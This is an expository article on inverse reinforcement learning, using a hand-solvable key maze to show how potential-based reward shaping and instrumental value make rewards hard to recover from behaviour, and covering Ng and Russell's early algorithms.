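# Instrumental value in rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning

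## Rewards, values and the inference from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists have worked on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two literatures together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

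People often do things for the sake of something else, which makes it hard to infer their rewards from their behaviour. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but her choice is the same in both. An algorithm that infers "Alice likes vegetables" therefore fits the observed behaviour perfectly but could still be wrong about what she likes.

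### Markov decision processes

To infer a reward, an observer needs a model of the agent's situation, and almost all of this literature uses the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and these probabilities are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

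Authors differ on what the reward may depend on. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses r(s,a,s′), which depends on the state, the action and the next state. Rawat and Rust use r(s,a), and Marklund and colleagues use a reward on states alone. The choice matters because rewarding an agent for being in a state can produce quite different behaviour from rewarding it for arriving there.

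A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the sum.

Three quantities follow from this. The value-to-go V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is their difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). With no policy attached, V, Q and A refer to the best policy, and for that policy the Bellman equation ties them together:

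Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = max Q(s,a), over the actions a

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The best action therefore has an advantage of zero, while any other action has a negative advantage equal in size to the value the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards.

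With γ below 1 and finitely many states and actions, exactly one V solves these equations. Rawat and Rust explain that one can start from any guess at V and converge on the solution by repeatedly applying the right-hand side, since each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The reward, dynamics and discount factor therefore determine every value. Inferring reward from behaviour carries no such guarantee of a unique answer, and Gleave and Toyer call IRL underconstrained because many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour.

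### Terminal and instrumental value

Terminal value is the value that something has for an agent in itself. Instrumental value is the value that something has only because it leads to something else that the agent values. Philosophers standardly separate the two by repeatedly asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need, which is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. The answers eventually reach something that is good for its own sake, from which everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness. Many philosophers call terminal value "intrinsic", but Christine Korsgaard prefers "final" because she thinks "intrinsic" should describe value that rests on a thing's own internal properties. An object can have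 both terminal and instrumental value, as a fine tool does for an owner who needs it and also enjoys having it.

The Bellman equation contains this distinction. The term r(s,a) is what the agent gets now, for its own sake, and the term γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) is what it gets through what comes next. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that IRL conflates reward and value by treating a person's valuation of outcomes as a reward function, and it calls for a framework that can express both that we value an outcome and why. This is a fair criticism of how IRL is practised but less so of the mathematics, because a Markov decision process keeps reward and value apart for anyone who already knows r. Choices respond to V or Q, and the conflation happens when an observer records evidence about these as r.

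### The key maze

A toy problem small enough to solve by hand illustrates the distinction. An agent stands outside a locked room with treasure inside. In state N it has no key. The action "fetch" takes it to state K, where it has the key, while "try door" leaves it in N. In K, "open" leads to the doorway D and "wait" changes nothing. In D, "enter" leads to the treasure room T and "wait" changes nothing. T gives a reward of 1 for one step, and the episode then stops in an end state with zero value. All other states give zero reward, every action is deterministic, and γ = 0.9.

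Working backwards from V(T) = 1 gives the other values. The doorway is one step from T, so V(D) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9 for each further step back gives V(K) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and V(N) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

| State | Reward | V | Action | Leads to | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (no key) | 0 | 0.729 | fetch | K | 0.729 | 0 |
| | | | try door | N | 0.6561 | −0.0729 |
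| K (key in hand) | 0 | 0.81 | open | D | 0.81 | 0 |
| | | | wait | K | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| D (doorway) | 0 | 0.9 | enter | T | 0.9 | 0 |
| | | | wait | D | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| T (treasure room) | 1 | 1 | collect | end | 1 | 0 |

Mistakes in this maze have negative advantages because each one wastes a step and so loses a tenth of the state's value.

The key has a value of 0.81 but a reward of 0. The agent would have no use for it if the treasure vanished. Yet the agent heads for the key, just as an agent rewarded for collecting keys would. For IRL, the main question about means and ends is whether an observer who sees only the behaviour can distinguish the key's reward from its value.

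### What the observer has, and what the reward is for

The observer's data are thin. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the standard set-up as a fixed log of states, actions and next states from one or more experts, in which rewards never appear. For the key maze the log shows the agent fetching the key, opening the door and entering, over and over. The observer usually also knows the dynamics or estimates them from the log, and often takes γ as given. The algorithm then returns a reward function under which the logged behaviour is the best available, or close to it. (Real demonstrators make mistakes, and many later methods assume one who takes better actions more often without always taking the best.)

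An observer who only wants a machine to do what the expert did can copy the policy without inferring a reward. This is imitation learning, and it doesn't assume that the expert wants anything. One reason to infer the reward is that a policy is specific to the surroundings in which the expert used it. Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Alexander gives the example of driving. Nobody wants to write out every rule of good driving and decide how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but recordings of human drivers already contain those trade-offs.

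An econometric case that Rawat and Rust describe shows more clearly why a reward is needed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and that tax has varied so little that past behaviour contains almost no evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. A model that only copied their behaviour would predict the same purchases after a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners want and then computed how the market would settle under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. On a larger scale, the Google Maps team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes recommended using that reward improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

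Other observers want to know the reward itself. Ng and Russell's first motivation for IRL was to model how humans and animals learn. Kang mentions health economists who study treatment decisions to find out how physicians weigh risk against benefit. For that purpose, a reward that predicts the decisions but misdescribes the motive is wrong, even if no machine ever acts on it.

### Two altered mazes

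Both uses can be tried out on the key maze by changing its dynamics and leaving the agent's wants alone.

In the open-door maze, the door is unlocked, so "try door" in N leads straight to D. That action is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while "fetch" is still worth 0.729, so the best plan skips the key. V(N) rises to 0.81, the same as V(K), and holding the key no longer gives the agent an advantage, because the key had instrumental value only when the door was locked. An imitator that learned "in N, fetch" still fetches the key and gets 0.729, whereas an agent that replans with the true reward gets 0.81.

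The returning-key maze keeps the lock, and its only other change is that "wait" in K puts the key back and returns the agent to N. This lowers the Q-value of waiting in K from 0.729 to 0.6561 and its advantage from −0.081 to −0.1539. The best plan is unchanged because an agent seeking the treasure already had no reason to wait.

Suppose that an observer of the original maze wrongly infers that the agent wants the key, and that the recovered reward gives an amount c for every step that begins with the key in hand. Waiting in K forever is worth 10c and opening the door is worth c + 0.81, so for any c above 0.09 the best plan is to stand still holding the key. The logged agent didn't do this, so those rewards are easy to rule out. Marklund and colleagues describe a real case of this failure in an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must traverse a ladder to obtain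 a key. The agent's reward function, learned from human preferences and demonstrations, rewarded promising positions as well as success, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

A bonus for picking up the key is harder to detect. Suppose the recovered reward adds a bonus b to the step from N to K. In the original maze the agent can take that step only once, so "fetch" is worth b + 0.729, while never fetching the key leaves the agent outside the door with a value of 0. Fetching is therefore best for every b above −0.729, and the later choices do not depend on b. An agent that likes picking up keys, one that is indifferent and one that mildly dislikes it all behave the same way. More data from the same maze will not distinguish them if the agent always takes its best action.

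These agents behave differently in the altered mazes. With the door open, fetching the key beats walking in once b exceeds 0.081. With the returning key, going back to pick it up again is worth 0.9 × (b + 0.729), which beats opening the door once b exceeds 0.171. At b = 0.2, an agent trained on that reward fetches a useless key in the open-door maze and earns 0.729 by the true reward. In the returning-key maze, it picks the key up and puts it back forever, earning nothing. The imitator would have earned 0.729 in both. The argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore holds when the reward is right or its errors are harmless, as they are under the kind of bonus known as potential-based shaping, but a reward with harmful errors can do worse than a copy of the behaviour it explains.

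## 1999: the shaping theorem and how a key comes to be rewarded

Potential-based shaping grew out of the difficulty of training agents on tasks where the true reward is rare. An agent that gets 1 for the treasure and 0 for everything else must find the treasure by chance before it can learn anything, so programmers often add small rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple functions first. The risk is that the agent learns to pursue the added rewards instead of the task.

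### Bonuses that agents farm

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each lap earned a reward on the stretch towards the goal and no penalty on the way back.

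Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a slide presentation of the paper that solved this problem, illustrates it with four positions in a row before a goal. The step into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. Suppose a programmer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent can gain 1 per round trip by moving between two positions indefinitely. Without discounting, this eventually exceeds the 100. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem, because a round trip then gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as it did without the bonus.

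Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such "bugs" to bonuses that reward progress without penalizing its loss. They also proved that bonuses that reward progress and penalize its loss in the right amounts never change the best policy.

### The theorem

Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and call it the potential. Then add this to the reward of every step from s to s′:

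F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward for each step is the discounted potential of the state it reaches minus the potential of the state it leaves. In Klassen's repaired example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the discount factor γ is 1.

The sufficiency half of the theorem is that for any potential, any dynamics and any true reward, a policy is best under the shaped reward exactly when it is best under the true one. The necessity half is that if no potential can produce F, then for some dynamics and some true reward, no policy that is best with F added is best without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automatic feature selection, restates the necessity half in full. The only other change that Ng and colleagues list as always harmless is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and shifting them, which is familiar from utility theory. According to *Reward Shaping*,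 Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 as part of what he called the transformation method, though the necessity half came with the 1999 paper.

Sufficiency follows from adding up the shaping terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each discounted by its delay:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket pays γΦ(s₁) and the second charges γΦ(s₁). The second pays γ²Φ(s₂) and the third charges it again. Everything in the middle cancels, and after n steps the sum is

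γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term shrinks to nothing as n grows. The total is then −Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took. Since this is true of every path, it is also true on average over paths, whatever the policy and the dynamics. An agent that starts in s, takes action a and then follows any policy therefore collects what it would have collected anyway, minus Φ(s):

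Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Here Q′ and V′ are the values under the shaped reward. The shift is the same for every action in a state, so it cannot change the ranking of the actions. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. The advantages don't change either, because Φ(s) cancels in Q′ − V′. The result also holds for imperfect demonstrators. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the same shift for the soft Q-values used to model demonstrators who only tend towards better actions.

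The theorem needs one more condition when episodes end, which Ng and colleagues' original statement for continuing tasks leaves out. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the usual remedy, setting the potential of every end state to zero, to later work by Marek Grześ. Without this condition, shaping can change which behaviour is best. In the key maze, suppose Φ is 0 in N and −2 in the end state. Going for the treasure takes four steps to the end, so its shaped value from N is 0.729 − 2 × 0.9⁴, or about −0.58. Staying outside for ever is worth 0, so the agent never goes in. Further shaping rewards in the end state would make up the missing amount if they continued for ever, but the agent doesn't receive them because the episode has ended.

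### What a single step's reward can look like

The guarantee applies to total reward over an episode, and the rewards of individual steps can be misleading. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task with lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because death ends the episode and raises the potential from −0.5 to 0. Yet an episode that ends in lava and one that ends at the goal receive the same discounted total of shaping reward, 1, and only the task's own reward distinguishes them. Someone who read the shaping reward step by step as a list of what the agent wants would conclude that it wanted to enter the lava more than it wanted to approach the goal.

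Bahrpeyma writes that a cycle of states can collect positive shaping reward, but that no policy can gain an advantage over another by going round it. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that waits forever in a state of potential −1 receives a shaping reward of 0.1 per step, which adds up to 1 after discounting. Every other policy that starts there also receives a total of 1. This is more accurate than Wiewiora's statement in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping.

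None of this requires a sensible potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to supply the potential, since misjudging how promising a state is does not change the best policy. Such a misjudgement can still waste a great deal of training, because the speed of learning depends on the potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

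### Why other bonuses are unsafe

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the potential with its namesake in physics, where the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends on the start and end points and not on the route. They prove that a bounded reward whose discounted total is the same along all infinite paths from a given start must come from a potential. An F without a potential therefore gives a larger total bonus along one path than along another from the same state. Roughly speaking, if the agent has to choose between those two paths in a world where the true reward slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus, adding F reverses the choice.

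The previous section's plain bonus b for picking up the key can't be derived from a potential. Waiting in K gives no bonus, so 0.9Φ(K) − Φ(K) must be zero, which means Φ(K) is zero. Trying the locked door in N forces Φ(N) to be zero in the same way, so the bonus for the step from N to K would have to be zero instead of b. The bonus b was harmless in the original maze but did harm in the altered ones once it was large enough, and even a tiny bonus does harm there if the treasure is small enough.

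*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar observation about reward functions that language models write. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which path the agent prefers. These rewards are not potential-based, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that they preserve the optimal policy.

Ng and colleagues proved the necessity half of the theorem for a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any action in any state might lead anywhere. Real designers usually know more. In a maze, a designer may be unsure where the walls are but sure that the agent can only move between adjacent cells. Jenner and colleagues show that potentials remain the only safe additions even then, as long as the agent might have separate actions for reaching any two states that can follow the current one. Their result still requires additions to be safe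 under every dynamics that fits this partial knowledge and under every true reward. When the dynamics are fixed and fully known and there is only one behaviour to explain, many more rewards fit, as the plain key bonus shows.

### The best potential is the value-to-go

If every potential is safe, the designer can choose the one that helps most. Ng and colleagues single out Φ = V, the value-to-go under the best policy. Since V′ = V − Φ, this makes the shaped value of every state zero. There is then nothing left to learn about the future. In the key maze with Φ = V, fetching the key pays 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, while waiting with the key in hand pays 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. An agent that looked only one step ahead would already act perfectly. (The expected reward of each action under this potential is its advantage.)

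A designer who knew V would not need to train an agent, so the practical advice is to approximate V. Klassen describes two of the paper's experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the other and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the number of grid steps to the goal divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of the total reward still to come. Ng and colleagues also tried half that potential.

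The second experiment is closer to the key maze. The agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals already achieved and t is an estimate of how many steps a direct trip to the goal would take. Each flag collected raises the potential by t/5. The true reward is −1 per step, with no term for flags, so the shaping rewards the agent for collecting flags that matter only as steps toward the goal. Ng and colleagues report that potentials built from distances and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

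A good potential is thus a guess at instrumental value, and shaping deliberately builds that guess into the reward. This helps an engineer who wants to train an agent faster, but it is a serious obstacle for an observer trying to infer the reward from behaviour, because the rewards with and without the bonuses for flags have the same best policies. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer cannot in general use an optimal agent's demonstrations to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, unless the observer restricts the rewards that the IRL method may return.

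### The key maze with a shaped reward

Suppose that an observer of the key maze recovers a reward shaped by the potential Φ(K) = Φ(D) = Φ(T) = 1, with Φ = 0 in N and in the end state. This potential crudely treats having the key as being as good as having the treasure. Fetching the key raises the potential from 0 to 1, so the recovered reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Every action in K and D keeps the potential at 1 and has a recovered reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Collecting the treasure earns the true reward of 1, but the potential falls from 1 to 0, so the recovered reward is 0.

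| State | Φ | Action | Leads to | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value | Shaped V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (no key) | 0 | fetch | K | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| | | try door | N | 0 | 0.6561 | |
| K (key in hand) | 1 | open | D | −0.1 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| | | wait | K | −0.1 | −0.271 | |
| D (doorway) | 1 | enter | T | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| | | wait | D | −0.1 | −0.19 | |
| T (treasure room) | 1 | collect | end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

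Working backwards from T, which is worth 0, gives the other values. Entering from D gives a reward of −0.1 and leads to T, so D is worth −0.1. Opening the door from K gives a reward of −0.1 and leads to D, so K is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.19. Fetching the key from N is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.19) = 0.729, as it was under the true reward. Every shaped value equals the original value minus the potential, as the theorem requires.

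The best policy is still to fetch, open, enter and collect. Once the agent has been rewarded for the key, it moves on because standing still gives a reward of −0.1 at every step, and this stops only when the episode ends. Each mistake reduces its return by as much as before. Waiting in K is 0.081 worse than opening the door, and waiting in D is 0.09 worse than entering.

But taken at face value, this reward describes an agent that wants a key, mildly dislikes everything it does afterwards and does not care about treasure. The agent's logged behaviour is consistent with that description.

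### The same reward in the altered mazes

Whether this misdescription does harm depends on how the observer stores the reward. Many IRL methods return a function of the state and action, which in the key maze is a table with one number for each row above. The alternative is a function r(s,a,s′) that also depends on the next state. In the original maze, the state and action determine the next state, so the two forms give the same rewards and the observer can't use the log to choose between them. If the dynamics change, the two forms can give different rewards.

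In the open-door maze, "try door" leads straight to the doorway, but the (s,a) table still lists 0 for that action because it went nowhere in the original maze. Trying the door is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, while fetching the key is still worth 0.729, so the agent walks past the open door to pick up a useless key. This loses only a modest amount of true reward.

The damage is much greater in the returning-key maze. "Wait" in K now puts the key back and returns the agent to N, but the table still gives a penalty of only 0.1 for it. The agent can get 0.9 for fetching the key, lose 0.1 one step later by putting it back, and repeat. Each round trip is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81 and takes two steps, so repeating it for ever is worth 0.81/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.26. Going for the treasure is worth only 0.729, so the agent keeps fetching the key and never collects any true reward.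 It fails for the same reason as the circling bicycle, because the reward for progress is much larger than the penalty for undoing it.

The observer can instead keep the potential and compute the shaping reward from the states that the agent actually leaves and reaches. In the open-door maze, the step from N to D raises the potential from 0 to 1 and gives a reward of 0.9. Trying the door is then worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.81, so the agent walks in. In the returning-key maze, putting the key back lowers the potential from 1 to 0 and gives a reward of −1. Taking the key and putting it back is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, so the agent opens the door.

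| Maze | Plan from N | Value under the true reward | Shaped reward as a table over (s,a) | Shaped reward as a function of (s,a,s′), potential intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | fetch the key, then open and enter | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| | walk through the open door | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| Returning key | fetch the key, then open and enter | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| | fetch and return the key for ever | 0 | 4.26 | 0 |

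The last column matches the true reward for every plan because Φ(N) is 0. If Φ(N) were not 0, the two would differ by the same constant in each case.

The harm therefore comes from fixing the old dynamics into the reward, and the payment for the key is innocent as long as its counterpart stays in place. *Reward Shaping* shows where the dynamics get in. To shape a reward that cannot depend on the next state, one has to average over the next states:

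r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward has the original transition probabilities P built into it. It stays fixed when the dynamics change, so the extra rewards no longer cancel along the path. Fu and colleagues make this argument for deterministic dynamics. Their general claim also covers shaped rewards on (s,a,s′). Taken literally, that conflicts with the 1999 theorem, because an intact shaping term leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. Their worked example uses a reward on (s,a), for which the claim is correct.

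However, allowing the reward to depend on s′ is not enough to protect the observer. The original log contains no step from N to D and none from K back to N. An observer using a plain lookup table over pairs of states would have to guess those entries, and if they are set to zero, the agent fails in both altered mazes as before. The round trip with the key becomes slightly more attractive, at about 4.74, because putting the key back no longer carries a penalty. The observer can fill in the missing entries by using the fact that the extra rewards have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent did visit N, K and D, so an observer who has separated out a potential for each of them can calculate the extra reward for a step between any two, including steps that were never taken.

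### A potential as a starting guess

Wiewiora's 2003 note explains in what sense a potential is knowledge about the world rather than something the agent wants. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, the learner moves its estimate Q(s,a) part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state.

Wiewiora compares two learners. The first receives the shaping reward at every step. The second receives only the true reward, but its table starts higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. He proves by induction that if both go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts. Suppose the changes have been equal so far. On the next step, the first learner's error includes the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second learner gets no shaping reward, but its estimates for the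 next and current states are still higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). Its error adds γ times the next estimate and subtracts the current one, so it includes the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal, and so are the next changes to the tables.

In the key maze, if the first learner's table starts at zero, the second learner's starts at 1 for every action in K, D and T. When they first fetch the key, the first learner receives a reward of 0.9. The second receives no reward, but it reaches a state with an estimated value of 1, which is discounted by one step, so it raises its estimate for fetching the key by the same amount as the first. When they open the door, the first receives a penalty of 0.1. The second moves between two states that each have an estimated value of 1, and it lowers its estimate for opening the door because the value of the next state is discounted.

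The second learner's initial guess is too high, since K is really worth 0.81 and D 0.9. With experience, the second learner's table ends up at the true Q-values. The first learner's table ends up lower by Φ, at −0.19 for K and −0.1 for D, which are the true values minus the second learner's guess.

A potential therefore works like an initial estimate of how good each state is, which the agent has before it tries anything. A poor estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work which found that a learner may need exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time if its initial Q-values are too low, whereas optimistic values keep that time polynomial in deterministic environments. The potential can also change during training. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko under which the best policies stay the same if the shaping reward at each step subtracts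 the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the updated potential of the state it reaches.

Wiewiora also proves that the two learners choose their next action with identical probabilities, provided that the choice depends only on differences between Q-values. The usual selection rules meet this condition, including softmax and always taking the action with the highest Q-value. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for tables and should not be assumed for neural networks or for every learning rule. Where it does hold, the observer's problem is harder than the 1999 theorem alone would suggest, because even with a complete record of the agent's learning, including its early mistakes, the observer cannot tell whether the agent was rewarded for the key or only started with a high estimate of its value.

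The two learners also behave alike in the altered mazes, as long as the first one's shaping reward depends on the next state. Both would learn that the open door leads to the treasure sooner and that returning the key gains nothing. A learner with the (s,a) table would never learn this, however long it trained, because the table includes assumptions about where each action leads as well as how good the states are, and a learner corrects its value estimates from experience but takes its reward as given.

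## 2000 to 2004: the first algorithms and the case for any reward that fits

Since many rewards explain the same behaviour, an IRL algorithm has to choose among them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published a year after the shaping theorem, Ng and Russell described every reward under which a known policy is best, then proposed a rule for picking one. They call the existence of many fitting rewards "degeneracy", and it is a key issue for all three of the paper's algorithms.

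### The rewards that fit

Ng and Russell's condition concerns rewards on states alone. Write r for the list of rewards and V for the list of values. P* is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes the demonstrated action in every state, and Pₐ is the table when it takes some other action a. The values of the demonstrated policy satisfy

V = r + γP*V, and therefore V = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r

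where I is the identity matrix. All actions in a state give the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. The demonstrated action is best if the state it leads to is worth at least as much, on average, as the state that any other action leads to. That means P*V ≥ PₐV, and substituting for V gives the condition on the reward:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every other action a

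The demonstrated policy is best if and only if this holds, as The Gradient explains. The all-zero reward always passes. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, add that any constant reward passes too, since it makes every state equally valuable. (This needs a process that never stops. In the key maze, a constant positive reward that ends with the episode would make the agent dawdle.)

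The other action in N, K and D leaves the agent where it is, so in the maze the condition is simply

V(N) ≤ V(K) ≤ V(D) ≤ V(T)

The value of the doorway is r(D) + 0.9V(T), which is at most V(T) if r(D) is at most a tenth of V(T). If the treasure gives 1, the doorway can give up to 0.1 per step. Likewise, the rewards in K and N can be up to a tenth of the value of the next state on the path. For example, a reward of 0.05 per step in both K and D, with 1 in T, gives N, K, D and T values of 0.8145, 0.905, 0.95 and 1. Fetching, opening and entering are all still strictly best.

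The condition therefore excludes only the rewards for the key that make the agent stand still, as in the first section. It sets no lower limit on the reward in N, so a large penalty for being without a key also fits.

### Choosing one of them

Ng and Russell's rule favours small rewards that are zero in most states and that clearly separate the demonstrated action from the next best one. The algorithm adds up the gaps in value between the demonstrated action and the best alternative in each state, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, where λ is a number that the observer chooses. It selects the rewards that maximise this total. It also keeps every reward between −r_max and r_max, because otherwise doubling all the rewards would double the gaps. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

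Zhu and colleagues write the gap as a difference in the expected value of the next state. A difference in Q-values would also include the factor γ, which only changes the λ that produces each solution. They prove that the all-zero reward is the solution once λ reaches a threshold, λ_max. To get the "simplest" reward that isn't zero everywhere, they recommend searching for a λ just below that threshold.

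One of the paper's other two algorithms is for problems with too many states to list. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of state features and checks the condition only at a sample of states. Violations count double against a reward instead of ruling it out, as Martin explains in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The other algorithm is for cases where the observer has only trajectories. It estimates the demonstrator's value from them and searches for weights under which the demonstrator does better than a set of other policies. It then trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the set and repeats.

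### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on three tasks. The GitHub user Shaz-5 has since rebuilt the tasks and describes them in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* as follows:

- In a 5 × 5 grid, the agent travels from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, and each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward closely approximated the true one.
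- In the mountain-car task, a car must reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 per step until it does. The algorithm built the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and the result had the structure of the true reward.
- In a continuous version of the grid, the agent moves 0.2 at a time with some noise, and the true reward is 1 in one corner square and 0 elsewhere. The version that works from trajectories produced "reasonable solutions".

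Zhu and colleagues ran the linear program on a 16 × 16 grid with λ = 2. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random reward scores around 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the true best policy in 94 per cent of states. The constraints ensure that the true best policy is also optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6 per cent are probably states where two or more actions are tied under that reward.

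These results are encouraging, but an open grid is an easy test of whether a recovered reward distinguishes means from ends. The grid has many routes to the goal, and no square is like the key, which the agent must have before it can go further. Mountain car comes closer to having such a required step, since the car is too weak to drive straight up and usually has to back up the opposite slope first.

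### What the rule selects in the key maze

Bound the rewards by 1 and hold the end state's reward at 0. The gaps in N, K and D are V(K) − V(N), V(D) − V(K) and V(T) − V(D), while T has only one action and adds nothing. The intermediate values cancel, so the sum of the gaps is V(T) − V(N). Since V(T) = r(T) and V(N) = r(N) + 0.9r(K) + 0.81r(D) + 0.729r(T), this is

V(T) − V(N) = 0.271r(T) − r(N) − 0.9r(K) − 0.81r(D)

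The penalty subtracts λ from the objective for each unit of reward, positive or negative. The algorithm therefore makes a reward nonzero only if its coefficient here is larger than λ, and then sets it to its bound.

| λ | r(N) | r(K) | r(D) | r(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.271 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.271 to 0.81 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.81 to 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
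| above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

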